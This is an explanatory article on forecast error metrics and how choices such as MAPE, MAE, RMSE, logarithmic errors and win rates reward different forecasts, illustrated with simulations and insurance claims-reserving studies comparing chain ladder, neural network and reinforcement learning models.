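Gneiting tested how easily a mismatched metric can reward a poor forecaster. He simulated a volatile daily asset value $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance changes each day according to $\sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.2\,Y_{t-1} + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$, so a large asset value on one day makes large values more likely on the next. The mean of $Y_t$ is $\sigma_t^2$, which averages 1 over the long run.

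Three forecasters each made 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts of this value. The statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$, each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Gneiting scored them on four metrics, including relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. The last column follows from the long-run average of 1.

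| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error | Expected error on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 | +400% |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 | −95% |

*Percentage and relative errors are ratios, so 1 means 100%.*

The pessimist, who used no information, beat the statistician on absolute error and absolute percentage error. The optimist won on relative error. The statistician came first only on squared error, which is the one metric of the four that rewards forecasting the mean.

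The pessimist's lead on absolute error was only about 1%, and Gneiting's process is unusually skewed, since its median is less than half its mean. The lead on percentage error was much larger because many outcomes were close to zero, where even a small miss is a very large percentage of the outcome. In this process, the expected percentage error keeps falling as the forecast approaches zero, so there is no best positive forecast.

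Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge but changes the forecast to suit each metric. Mr. Bayes had the best score on all four, tying with the statistician on squared error:

| Metric | Mr. Bayes's forecast | Score | Expected error on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sigma_t^2$ | 5.07 | 0% |
| Absolute error | $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ | 0.86 | −54.5% |
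| Absolute percentage error | almost zero | 1.00 | −100% |
| Relative error | $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ | 0.75 | +137% |

Absolute error does reward knowledge of the process, since Mr. Bayes's 0.86 is well below the pessimist's 0.96. The statistician lost on that metric because she forecast means, whereas medians minimize expected absolute error. But Mr. Bayes's medians add up to less than half of the expected total.

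Businesses often use absolute percentage error. In three surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it and only 6% to 10% used squared error. He suggests that businesses like percentages because most of what they forecast, such as demand, sales and costs, is never negative. Practice may have changed, but a company that picks its sales model by MAPE and then adds up the forecasts has reason to expect low totals, because MAPE favors models that forecast low.

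The same mismatch can arise between training and testing, because models learn by minimising a loss function, which is a scoring function applied to the training data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) repeats a warning by forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa that training a model on squared error makes little sense if the model will be evaluated by MAE. If models with different training losses are compared by MAE, the ones that learned to predict medians could score better for that reason alone.

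### Two items and their sum

Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, worked through an example with two items. Each follows a moderately skewed gamma distribution over positive values, with density $y e^{-y}$, a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.678. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, whose median is $\ln 2$, so the percentage-error target is 0.693.

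He then found the best forecast of the sum of the two items under each metric. A formula gives this forecast for uncorrelated items, but for correlated items he simulated a million pairs and searched for the forecast with the lowest error.

| Metric | Best forecast per item | Sum of the two forecasts | Best forecast of the sum, uncorrelated | Best forecast of the sum, correlation 0.78 | Best forecast of the sum, correlation −0.66 |
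|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

With squared error, the item forecasts always add up to the best forecast of the sum. With absolute error, they fall short by 9% when the items are uncorrelated, 2% when the correlation is positive and 12% when it is negative. With percentage error, they fall short by 48%, 17% and 61% respectively.

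The correlation changes the shape of the sum's distribution. If two identical items always had the same outcome, the sum would be twice one item, and its median would be twice the item's median. With a negative correlation, a high outcome for one item tends to come with a low outcome for the other, so the sum stays closer to 4. This moves its median and its percentage-error target closer to 4 too.

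A larger portfolio of independent items has the same effect on the total. With 10,000 of Kolassa's items, the mean, the median and the percentage-error target of the total all lie within 2 units of 20,000, so it hardly matters which target the metric has for a single forecast of the total. It matters a great deal for item forecasts that will be added up, because the item medians sum to only about 16,800 and the items' percentage-error targets to about 6,900.

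### Should forecasts that must add up be scored by squared error?

Forecasters call a set of forecasts *coherent* if the item forecasts add up to the forecast for the total. A retailer might need forecasts for each product in each shop, for each region and for the whole chain, and will usually want them to add up. Kolassa argues that the only sensible accuracy measures for coherent forecasts are squared error, its square root and weighted sums of squared errors. He calls the MAPE "inherently nonsensical" for this purpose and says that the MAE and the WAPE may be as well.

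Kolassa compares the problem to forecasts of the 95% quantile, the level that demand exceeds only one time in twenty. The 95% quantile for several sites together is almost always lower than the sum of their separate 95% quantiles, because the sites rarely all have an exceptional day at once. Nobody with statistical training would expect these forecasts to add up. The median is the 50% quantile, so he sees no reason to expect medians to add up either.

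By Kolassa's account, George Athanasopoulos and Nikolaos Kourentzes treat coherence as a key requirement in *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* and don't recommend the MAPE, but one of their recommendations conflicts with his objection to absolute measures. Absolute measures include the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's MAE by the MAE of a simple benchmark forecast on past data. Kolassa accepts most of their other arguments.

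Hyndman and Koehler proposed scaled errors as the standard measure in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). They argued that the measures in use at the time could be infinite or undefined in common situations. Scaling also removes the units, so a forecaster can average the errors of a product that sells ten units a week and one that sells ten thousand.

These are good reasons to scale errors, whether absolute or squared. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) scales squared errors, so a forecaster can put items on a common scale and keep the mean as the target. *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering* (2024) uses RMSSE to compare forecasts of tourism and mortality, and cites Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes to support the claim that it suits hierarchies.

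The RMSSE averages the squared errors of one item over several periods before taking the square root. A claim has only one outcome, its final cost, so the square root of its squared error is its absolute error, and averaging over claims makes the median the target again. To keep the mean as the target, the metric has to average the squared errors over claims before taking the root.

Kolassa makes an exception for symmetric distributions, where the mean and the median are equal. The items' medians then sum to the mean of the total, so the MAE or MASE is a reasonable choice. This applies to items such as the electricity use of a large district, if the errors are about as likely to be high as low and of similar size in both directions.

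Even when the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, the forecast that minimizes the expected MAPE can be below both the mean and the median. If an outcome is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150, its mean and median are both 100, but the best forecast under MAPE is 50, with an expected MAPE of 39% compared with 44% for a forecast of 100. Forecasting 50 for every such item would make the total 50% too low on average.

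Many items have distributions that are far from symmetric. Kolassa gives the example of daily sales of one product in one shop, which are often small whole numbers. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days and five units on the others, its median is zero and its mean is 2. Forecasting zero every day gives a lower MAE (2.0) than forecasting the mean (2.4), but a shop that added up the zero forecasts would order nothing. According to *On Forecast Stability* (2023), the MASE favours all-zero forecasts on data like this, and the organisers of M5, a large retail forecasting competition, used a version of the RMSSE because so many of its series contained zeros.

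Insurance claims are also skewed. In the 82,017 workers' compensation claims that Fissler and colleagues use, a few very expensive claims pull the mean far above the median. The first ten claims listed have a median cost of 1,860 and a mean of 17,480, and one claim of 129,367 makes up about three-quarters of their total. Each worker's pay and the initial case estimate predict some of this spread, so the distribution of a single claim's cost given that information may be less skewed. The exception for symmetric distributions applies only if that distribution is close to symmetric. A modeller can check this by comparing the mean and median costs of claims with similar forecasts.

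Kolassa's argument is strongest for skewed items whose forecasts someone will add up, but his claim that only squared error works is too narrow. Any scoring function that is strictly consistent for the mean, including QLIKE for positive outcomes, also rewards forecasting the mean, and the items' means add up to the mean of their total. He also suggests forecasting the whole joint distribution of the items. A forecaster could then use the mean for a total and a different feature of the distribution for a decision about one item, and these forecasts would not have to add up.

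## How do percentage and logarithmic errors weigh small and large items?

A metric's target determines the best forecast for a single item. To score a portfolio, the metric must also combine the errors of many items into one number, and metrics differ in how much weight they give each item. When a few items account for most of the money, this difference can determine which model ranks first.

### One large claim and 99 small ones

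Suppose an insurer has 99 claims that will cost 1,000 each and one that will cost 1,000,000. The small claims make up 9% of the total of 1,099,000. Two new models, again called A and B, forecast these claims. Model A forecasts 2,000 for every small claim and gets the large one exactly right. Model B gets every small claim right but forecasts 500,000 for the large one.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
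|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | +9.0% | −45.5% | A |
| WAPE | 9.0% | 45.5% | A |
| RMSE | 995 | 50,000 | A |
| MAPE | 99% | 0.5% | B |
| MALE | 0.69 | 0.007 | B |
| MSLE | 0.48 | 0.005 | B |

An insurer that used model B would set aside 500,000 too little, yet B's scores on the last three metrics are about 100 to 200 times better than A's.

The MAPE weights all 100 claims equally, whatever their size. Model A is 100% off on 99 claims, and model B is 50% off on the large one. If B forecast zero for the large claim, its MAPE would rise only to 1%, even though its total would be 91% too low.

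The MALE and the MSLE also give every claim the same weight. Each wrong forecast from either model is off by a factor of 2, which is a logarithmic error of 0.69. Model A makes this error 99 times and model B makes it once.

The WAPE is also an average of percentage errors, but it weights each one by the item's outcome:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \times \text{APE}_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

The large claim therefore has 91% of the weight. *ReasonCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting demand in online retail, uses the WAPE as its main metric partly because the WAPE gives more weight to high-volume observations.

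The RMSE depends most on the largest misses, which are often, but not always, on the largest items. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example in which two models each make 100 forecasts. One model misses every outcome by 2. The other misses 95 outcomes by 0.5 and five by 30. The second model has a slightly lower MAE (1.975 against 2) but a much higher RMSE (6.7 against 2). Its five large misses make up 76% of its total absolute error and 99.5% of its total squared error.

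### How quickly the weight grows with size

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, gives a formula that covers several of these metrics. It grew out of work at the US Census Bureau, where the items are places whose populations can range from a few hundred people to millions. The penalty for one item is

$$\lvert f - y \rvert^p \, y^q$$

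If a forecast is off by a fraction $k$ of the outcome, the miss is $ky$ and the penalty is $k^p y^{p+q}$. The sum $p + q$ therefore determines how much more a given percentage miss counts on a large item than on a small one. The last column of the table applies this to the 100 claims, assuming a model misses every claim by the same percentage.

| Penalty | $p$ | $q$ | $p+q$ | Large claim's share of the score |
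|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1% |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 91% |
| Squared error | 2 | 0 | 2 | 99.99% |
| Squared error divided by the outcome | 2 | −1 | 1 | 91% |

Logarithmic errors don't fit the formula, but they depend only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, so the large claim's share is again 1%.

Coleman argues that a penalty should weigh the same percentage miss more heavily on a larger item, which requires $p + q > 0$, but weigh the same miss in units less heavily on a larger item, which requires $q < 0$. Percentage error fails the first requirement, and absolute and squared errors fail the second. Squared error divided by the outcome meets both. Coleman takes this penalty from the Webster–Sainte-Laguë rule for allocating seats in a legislature.

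His example has six areas with populations from 100 to 100,000. The first set of forecasts is off by 2% in every area. The second is off by 1% everywhere except in the smallest area, where it is off by 10%, or ten people. The third is off by 3% in the largest area, 2% in the smallest and 1.7% in the rest.

| Forecasts | MAPE | Mean of squared error ÷ outcome | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2.00% | 11.1 | 2.0% |
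| Second set | 2.50% | 2.9 | 1.0% |
| Third set | 1.97% | 18.2 | 2.5% |

The MAPE and Coleman's penalty rank the three sets in opposite orders. The WAPE, calculated here from his figures, gives the same order as his penalty. Eight extra people in the smallest area were enough to put the second set last on MAPE.

Coleman's penalty is less suitable for forecasts that someone will add up. By the reweighting rule that Gneiting proved, dividing squared error by the outcome changes the best forecast from the mean to the harmonic mean, $1/\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$. For the earlier claims that cost 10, 20, 30, 40 or 400 with equal probability, the best forecast would be 23.7 instead of 100. The difference is small when the outcomes are fairly predictable, as populations usually are. Coleman also warns that forecasters could choose $p$ and $q$ to make their forecasts look better than a competitor's.

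A similar conflict appears in real data on insects and spiders. Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision-based estimation of small arthropod biomass*, trained neural networks to estimate an animal's dry mass from photographs. Their main dataset has 980 specimens weighing between 0.002 and 26 milligrams, with a median of about 0.1. They trained the same network with several loss functions, including these three:

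| Training loss | MAPE | MAE (mg) | RMSE (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | 33% | 0.228 | 0.871 |
| Absolute error | 41% | 0.179 | 0.624 |
| Absolute logarithmic error | 33% | 0.175 | 0.612 |

Training on percentage error gave a better MAPE than training on absolute error, but a worse MAE and RMSE. The difference in MAPE is several times its statistical uncertainty, while the difference in MAE is less certain because it depends on a few heavy specimens. On every metric, the network trained on logarithmic error did about as well as the better of the other two, so some of the differences probably reflect how well each network learned rather than a conflict between metrics.

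Impiö and colleagues warn that optimising percentage error can increase the error on the total, because it allows larger misses on heavy specimens. None of the five metrics they compare measures the total directly. Impiö and colleagues still prefer percentage errors if a researcher has to choose, because a model optimised for absolute error can be badly wrong about very small specimens.

### Forecasts that are too high or too low

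Percentage errors treat high and low forecasts differently. The table shows the penalties for different forecasts of a claim that costs 1,000.

| Forecast | Absolute percentage error | Absolute logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 4.61 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.30 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 900% | 2.30 |
| 100,000 | 9,900% | 4.61 |

If forecasts are never negative, the percentage error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. This helps explain why the MAPE favours low forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. The logarithmic error is the same size whether a forecast is double the actual value or half of it. If model A had forecast half the value of each of the 99 small claims instead of double, its MAPE would have been 49.5% instead of 99%, but its MALE would still have been 0.69.

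*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2021) recommends the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome for this reason. In its simulations, where errors grew in proportion to the outcome, this measure was far better than the MAPE at selecting the right model. It removes the asymmetry between ratios, but the geometric mean still minimizes squared logarithmic errors, so forecasts chosen this way can still add up to too little.

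Logarithmic errors can also give more weight to large items. *TARE* (2026), a method for scoring predictions of how long supercomputer jobs will run, weights each job's logarithmic error by the resources the job uses. Weighting the claims by their cost in the same way would give model A a score of 0.06 and model B 0.63, so A would rank first.

Weighting the absolute logarithmic error by the outcome itself raises its target. For the claims that cost between 10 and 400, the best forecast would become 400, which is four times the mean. A weight that the forecaster knows in advance, such as the number of processors a job requests, does not move the target.

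### A few wildly wrong ratios

The MALE and the MSLE rank models A and B the same way, but they can rank models differently when one is occasionally wrong by a very large factor. Suppose one model is off by a factor of 1.5 on each of 100 claims, and another is off by a factor of 1.2 on 98 of them but by a factor of 100 on the other two.

| Model | MALE | MSLE |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 on all 100 claims | 0.41 | 0.16 |
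| Factor of 1.2 on 98 claims, 100 on two | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The second model has the lower MALE but the higher MSLE. Its two worst claims contribute 34% of its MALE but 93% of its MSLE, because MSLE gives extra weight to large ratios between forecast and actual cost, even when little money is involved. If those two claims cost 50 each and the model forecast 5,000 for each, their errors would add only 9,900 to the forecast total.

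The 99-and-1 portfolio shows how differently MSLE and MALE can weigh a single large error. Model B would lose its lead on MSLE if it forecast less than about 1,011 for the claim of 1,000,000. To lose its lead on MALE, that forecast would have to be wrong by a factor of more than $2^{99}$, a 30-digit number.

### Outcomes and forecasts near zero

Percentage errors become very large when the outcome is close to zero. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, every forecast is 1 too high. The percentage error is 0.5% for an outcome of 200 and 200% for an outcome of 0.5. One of the ten outcomes is zero, and leaving it out gives a MAPE of 43%. The widely used software library scikit-learn keeps that outcome, divides by a tiny positive number instead of zero, and reports a MAPE of $4.5 \times 10^{14}$.

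Small but nonzero outcomes can also cause problems for percentage errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of hourly demand for rental bicycles in Seoul. An error of about 14 bicycles may be minor at a busy time, but it is a much larger percentage of demand in quiet periods, so those periods dominate the MAPE. In *Phorecaster365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi report which cases have an undefined percentage error instead of silently substituting a constant.

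Logarithmic errors can be very large if either the outcome or the forecast is close to zero. Forecasting 1,000 dollars for a claim with 1 dollar left to pay gives an error of 6.9, the same as forecasting 1,000 dollars for a claim with 1,000,000 dollars left to pay. The insurer would reserve 999 dollars too much for the first claim and 999,000 dollars too little for the second.

Avanzi and colleagues raise any forecast below one dollar to one dollar, so its logarithmic error is $\lvert \ln y \rvert$, where $y$ is the true unpaid amount. This error is 6.9 if the claim has 1,000 left to pay and 13.8 if it has 1,000,000. A forecast of −50,000 gets the same error as a forecast of 50 cents, so the score doesn't reflect how far below zero a forecast was.

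Even one such forecast can greatly increase the MSLE. Suppose a model's forecasts are 10% too high for 100 claims that each have 1,000 left to pay. If it instead forecasts a negative amount for one of them, its MALE rises from 0.10 to 0.16, but its MSLE rises from 0.009 to 0.49.

Another solution is to add 1 to both numbers before taking logarithms:

$$\ln(f_i + 1) - \ln(y_i + 1)$$

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that forecasting competitions, including one for Walmart sales and one for a grocery chain, have used metrics of this kind. The formula works when sales are zero. For example, a forecast of 1 for a product that sells nothing has an error of 0.69.

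Adding 1 to both the forecast and the outcome before taking logarithms hardly affects the errors on large items but reduces the weight of small ones. Forecasting 3,000 when the outcome is 1,000 gives an error of 1.10 with or without the added 1. Forecasting 3 when the outcome is 1 gives an error of 0.69 instead of 1.10. When the forecast and the outcome are both far below 1, the error is almost the same as the ordinary absolute error.

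Adding 1 before taking the logarithm makes the result depend on the unit of measurement, whereas an ordinary logarithmic error does not. When the 100 claims are in dollars, adding 1 changes almost nothing, and model B still wins with a MALE of 0.007, against 0.69 for model A. When they are in millions of dollars, the small claims become 0.001 each and barely affect the score, so model A wins with 0.0010, against 0.0029 for model B. A floor of 1 also depends on the unit, because it means one dollar in one dataset and one million dollars in another.

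### Counting which model is closer

A *win rate* is the share of items on which one model's forecast is closer to the outcome than another's. Avanzi and colleagues define the win rate of model A over model B as

$$\sum_i w_i \times \mathbf{1}\big(\lvert f_i^A - y_i \rvert < \lvert f_i^B - y_i \rvert\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if A is strictly closer and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, model B has a win rate of 99% in the 99-and-1 portfolio. If the weights are proportional to the claims' costs, model A has a win rate of 91%.

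Avanzi and colleagues mainly weight each claim by its true outstanding amount, the part of the cost that the insurer has not yet paid. A claim of 100,000 on which the insurer has already paid 95,000 then has a weight proportional to 5,000. They prefer this to equal weights because small claims could otherwise dominate the result, and because insurers care more about claims with a lot left to pay.

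Weighting claims equally also causes a problem when a model is compared with the claims handler's own case estimates. These estimates tend to approach the true amount as a claim nears settlement. Once an estimate is exactly right, no model can be closer, so even a perfect forecast isn't counted as better. Weighting by the amount outstanding reduces the influence of claims near settlement.

But a win rate doesn't measure how large the misses are, however the items are weighted. Suppose model B raises its forecast for the large claim from 500,000 to 999,000. Its total error shrinks from −45.5% to −0.1%, and it now beats model A on total error, WAPE and RMSE. Yet both win rates stay the same, because A's forecast for that claim is still closer by 1,000. A's cost-weighted win rate is still 91%, even though its forecasts total 99,000 too much and B's only 1,000 too little.

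In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler left out measures based on how often one method beats another because such measures do not show how large the errors are. Avanzi and colleagues do report the win rate, alongside the MALE, the MSLE and the error on the total reserve, but they advise against using it on its own.

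## What happened when insurance models were scored on both totals and claims?

An insurer doesn't know the full cost of a claim until it settles, which can take years. Until then, it has to forecast how much more each open claim will cost, and the sum of those forecasts is its reserve for reported claims. Three studies from 2026 compare models that make these forecasts and score the models on both the reserve and the individual claims.

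In some comparisons the ranking reversed, with one model closer on the total and another closer on the claims. In others, the models nearly tied at one level and were far apart at the other, or the same model won at both. The three teams share members, so the studies aren't fully independent.

### How an insurer forecasts its reserve

When a claim is reported, a handler makes the first estimate of its outstanding cost, called the case estimate. The handler may later revise it substantially after a court ruling, or slightly after a small change in the details. The handler's prediction of the final cost is the case estimate plus the payments so far.

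Insurers also owe money for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet. A model of individual claims has no data on these accidents, so insurers estimate their cost separately. In Richman and Wüthrich's real data, unreported claims made up 18% of the outstanding cost in accident insurance and 27% in liability insurance. The results below cover reported claims only.

Most insurers forecast the total with the chain ladder, which needs only the payments, grouped by the year of the accident. In this small example, the insurer has just finished its third year:

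| Accident year | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 | ? |
| 3 | 110 | ? | ? |

Payments on accident years 1 and 2 together grew from 220 to 330 in their second year, a factor of 1.5. Payments on accident year 1 grew from 150 to 165 in its third year, a factor of 1.1. The chain ladder assumes that later accident years will grow by the same factors. Accident year 2 should end at 180 × 1.1 = 198, with 18 still to pay. Accident year 3 should end at 110 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 181.5, with 71.5 still to pay, so the reserve is 18 + 71.5 = 89.5.

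In general, if $C_{i,j}$ is the amount paid on accident year $i$ after $j$ years, the growth factor is

$$\hat f_j = \frac{\sum_i C_{i,j+1}}{\sum_i C_{i,j}}$$

where the sums cover the accident years for which the insurer knows both amounts.

An actuary can also multiply the payments on a single claim by these factors, but the forecast is crude. A claim with no payments so far gets a forecast of zero, and a closed claim gets the same growth factor as an open one. Errors like these can largely cancel in the total, which helps explain why the method can forecast reserves well and single claims poorly. The ordinary factors also include growth from claims reported late, so Richman and Wüthrich remove that part before using the chain ladder as a benchmark for reported claims.

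They also show how to get from the chain ladder to machine learning. Instead of moving one year at a time, the actuary can multiply the latest payments by a single factor to forecast the final cost. In the example, accident years 1 and 2 have final costs of 165 and 198 (the 198 is itself a forecast). Dividing their sum by the 220 paid in total in their first years gives 1.65. This equals the product of the yearly factors, 1.5 × 1.1, so the reserve is the same. A regression or a neural network can then replace the single factor and use what the insurer knows about each claim.

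### Full payment histories or summaries

Avanzi and colleagues tested whether a neural network forecasts better when it receives every transaction on a claim instead of a summary. They used a program that imitates motor injury insurance to simulate 50 portfolios, each with about 30,000 claims and 250,000 transactions, from accidents spread over 40 quarters. They chose the program's most complex standard setting, in which inflation differs between small and large claims, so the chain ladder's assumption of stable growth fails. Because the data were simulated, they knew what every open claim would finally cost.

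The first model was a recurrent network, which processes payments and revisions of the case estimate in order and retains information from earlier ones. The second was a feed-forward network, which takes a fixed list of numbers, here including the number of payments, their average and maximum, the handler's latest prediction of the final cost, and the share of revisions that were upward. Both networks were trained on claims that had settled by the end of quarter 40 and then used to forecast the claims still open at that date. Both were fitted to the logarithm of the final cost, and their forecasts were then corrected to bring them closer to means.

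| Forecast | Mean total error | MALE | MSLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case estimates alone | −33.6% | 0.828 | 2.051 |
| Recurrent network | −6.0% | 0.629 | 0.934 |
| Feed-forward network | −7.7% | 0.550 | 0.633 |

*Averages over 50 simulated portfolios.*

The networks' ranking reversed between totals and single claims. The recurrent network had a smaller absolute total error than the feed-forward network in 33 of the 50 portfolios, but a lower MALE in only 3. Its forecasts for single claims were typically off by a factor of 1.88, compared with 1.73 for the feed-forward network.

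The lead on claims is much more reliable than the lead on totals. The models' mean errors on totals differ by only 1.7 percentage points, while the standard deviation of each model's error across portfolios was about 6 or 7 points. On the separate portfolio that Avanzi's team used to choose the networks' settings, the feed-forward network did better on both totals and claims. It overestimated the total by 7.6%, compared with 11.7% for the recurrent network, and its MALE was 0.313, compared with 0.331. An insurer with only that portfolio would have picked the feed-forward network for both purposes.

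The networks' forecasts differ too little in overall level to explain the reversal. Raising every claim forecast from the feed-forward network by 1.8% would have given it the same mean total error as the recurrent network, but would have changed each claim's logarithmic error by at most 0.018, less than the 0.079 gap in MALE.

Small claims can't be the whole explanation either, even though they count as much as large ones in the MALE and the MSLE. When Avanzi and colleagues weighted the win rate by outstanding cost, the recurrent network was closer than the feed-forward network on claims that made up only 45.4% of that cost. It also beat the case estimates less often, at 58.8% against the feed-forward network's 60.4%.

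The recurrent network probably also missed some claims by very large factors. Its MALE was 14% higher than the feed-forward network's, and its MSLE was 48% higher. The MSLE would have been only 31% higher if all the logarithmic errors had grown by the same proportion as the MALE. A few forecasts below the amount already paid could have caused the extra increase while hardly changing the reserve.

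Compared with the feed-forward network, the recurrent network forecast slightly more for claims reported 4 to 10 quarters earlier and slightly less for those reported 27 to 40 quarters earlier. According to Avanzi and colleagues, this made its reserve more balanced. The difference helps explain the recurrent network's better total, but not why the network forecast that way.

The networks differed in both structure and inputs, so either the memory or the ready-made summaries could explain the difference in results. Each network was trained only once per portfolio, and another random start could have given different forecasts. None of the claim-level metrics measures errors in dollars, so the feed-forward network's lead on claims might not hold for RMSE.

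The results also depended on how the claims were split between training and testing. A random split lets the models learn from later periods, which no insurer could do. With that split, the recurrent network's lead on totals shrank to 29 of 50 portfolios, and it had the lower MALE in 18 and the lower MSLE in 5.

### Forecasts that an agent revises each period

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, the agent revises its forecast for each claim once per period. It receives a reward for accuracy and a penalty for changing a forecast when no payment has occurred.

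The agent can learn from open claims, while the feed-forward network in the same study can learn only from settled ones because its training requires a known final cost. This difference could affect the reserve, since claims that stay open for a long time tend to be expensive.

The first test used five small simulated datasets from the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), a professional body for insurance actuaries. Each dataset has around 1,700 claims over 16 years. The other tests used the same simulator as Avanzi and colleagues, with 30 portfolios at its simplest setting and 30 at its most complex. At the simplest setting, the data fit the chain ladder's assumptions perfectly.

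| Data | Model | Mean total error | Mean RMSE per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Agent | −7.7% | 4,698 |
| CAS | Feed-forward network | +23.0% | 4,528 |
| CAS | Chain ladder | +51.0% | – |
| Simple | Agent | +1.8% | 1,182,792 |
| Simple | Feed-forward network | −1.5% | 409,841 |
| Simple | Chain ladder | +2.0% | – |
| Complex | Agent | −26.1% | 452,121 |
| Complex | Feed-forward network | −17.7% | 323,463 |
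| Complex | Chain ladder | +35.7% | – |

On the CAS data, the agent was much closer on the total, but the network had the lower RMSE on claims. The ranking technically reversed, but the RMSEs differ by less than 4% over only five datasets. It's safer to say that the agent clearly led on totals and the two nearly tied on claims. The study also describes the claim-level results as comparable.

The agent did at least as well as the network on recent claims and worse on older ones. The network did worst on the newest claims. Accident years 8 to 15 account for about 90% of the money outstanding in these datasets, so accuracy on recent claims matters most for the reserve. But the agent's totals were almost exactly right on only two of the five datasets, so its totals on the other three must have been about 13% too low on average.

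The pattern was the opposite on the simple data, where the two models had nearly equal totals but the agent's RMSE was almost three times as high. Most of the extra error came from older claims, and the two models had about the same RMSE on recent ones. The agent forecast far too much for many older claims and slightly too little for recent ones, so some of its errors cancelled in the total.

The forecasts are probably high because the agent can at most halve or double its forecast in each period, while the last large payment on a claim can remove almost the whole outstanding amount at once. Suppose a claim has 100,000 outstanding and the insurer pays 95,000 of it. An agent whose forecast had been exactly right could lower it only to 50,000, ten times the 5,000 that remains.

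In one of the 30 simple portfolios, this problem helped push the agent's total to 2.56 times the true amount. Without that portfolio, the agent's mean total error would change from +1.8% to about −3.5%, and the network would lead on both totals and claims. The two nearly tied on totals partly because this one very high total offset many low ones in the agent's average.

On the complex data, the network had the lowest error on both the total and individual claims. The simulator abruptly changes how claims behave in quarter 20. The agent's forecasts were good for accidents up to about quarter 25 but too low for later ones, which account for most of the outstanding money. The network's forecasts were too low throughout, but its overall shortfall was smaller.

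These comparisons can't show that reinforcement learning itself is better for totals or worse for claims, because the agent and the network differ in both how they learn and which claims they learn from. The team also chose both models' settings for accuracy on the portfolio total and gave large claims extra weight in training. Choosing the settings by RMSE might have changed the scores at both levels, although the team reports very similar results when it chose them by a weighted squared error.

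### Seven models on the same accident claims

Richman and Wüthrich used real claims. Their first portfolio was accident insurance, with claims old enough for the final costs to be known. They gave the models only the information the insurer had at the end of the fifth year, then compared the forecasts with those costs.

They trained their network on squared error and scored single claims by RMSE. Predicting the mean minimizes both, so a mismatch between the training and scoring targets can't explain any disagreement between the results for totals and single claims.

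The true total was 19,735. The network's estimate was 296 too low, and the chain ladder's was 774 too low. On individual claims, the network's RMSE was lower than the chain ladder's in three of the four accident years that still had payments to come, but by less than 1% in each. In the oldest of the four, the network's RMSE was 2.575, compared with 1.499 for the chain ladder.

That year accounts for under 2% of the outstanding cost, but each of its claims counts as much as any other in a pooled RMSE. If the four years had equal numbers of claims, the network's pooled RMSE would be about 5.01, slightly worse than the chain ladder's 4.93. The network would have the lower pooled RMSE only if the oldest year had fewer than about a quarter as many claims as each of the others. Whether the network does better on claims therefore depends on whether we count the years in which it has the lower error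 or pool all the claims.

A few weeks later, Richman and Wüthrich tested more models on the same portfolio in *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving*, including three linear regressions, a second network with a different design, and a transformer, a network that can process a claim's whole history. The table compares all seven models. Its third column is the sum of the absolute errors for each accident year.

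| Model | Miss on the total | Sum of yearly misses, signs dropped | RMSE, latest accident year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | −774 (−3.9%) | 1,350 | 8.240 |
| Regression on payments | −658 (−3.3%) | 1,626 | 8.218 |
| Regression on payments and open or closed status | +346 (+1.8%) | 872 | 8.135 |
| Regression on all details | +374 (+1.9%) | 970 | 8.121 |
| First network | −296 (−1.5%) | 1,166 | 8.177 |
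| Second network | +1,072 (+5.4%) | 1,072 | 8.114 |
| Transformer | +122 (+0.6%) | 838 | 8.129 |

The second network has the lowest RMSE for the latest year but the least accurate total of all seven models. Its total is further off than the chain ladder's, but its RMSE is lower in three of the four years.

This reversal happens because errors from different years can cancel in the total. The second network's forecasts were too high in all four years, by 159, 484, 297 and 132, so none of its errors offset each other. The transformer's errors were −57, +322, +158 and −301, which nearly add up to zero. The chain ladder's forecast was 1,046 too low in the latest year, but a forecast that was 288 too high in another year offset part of that.

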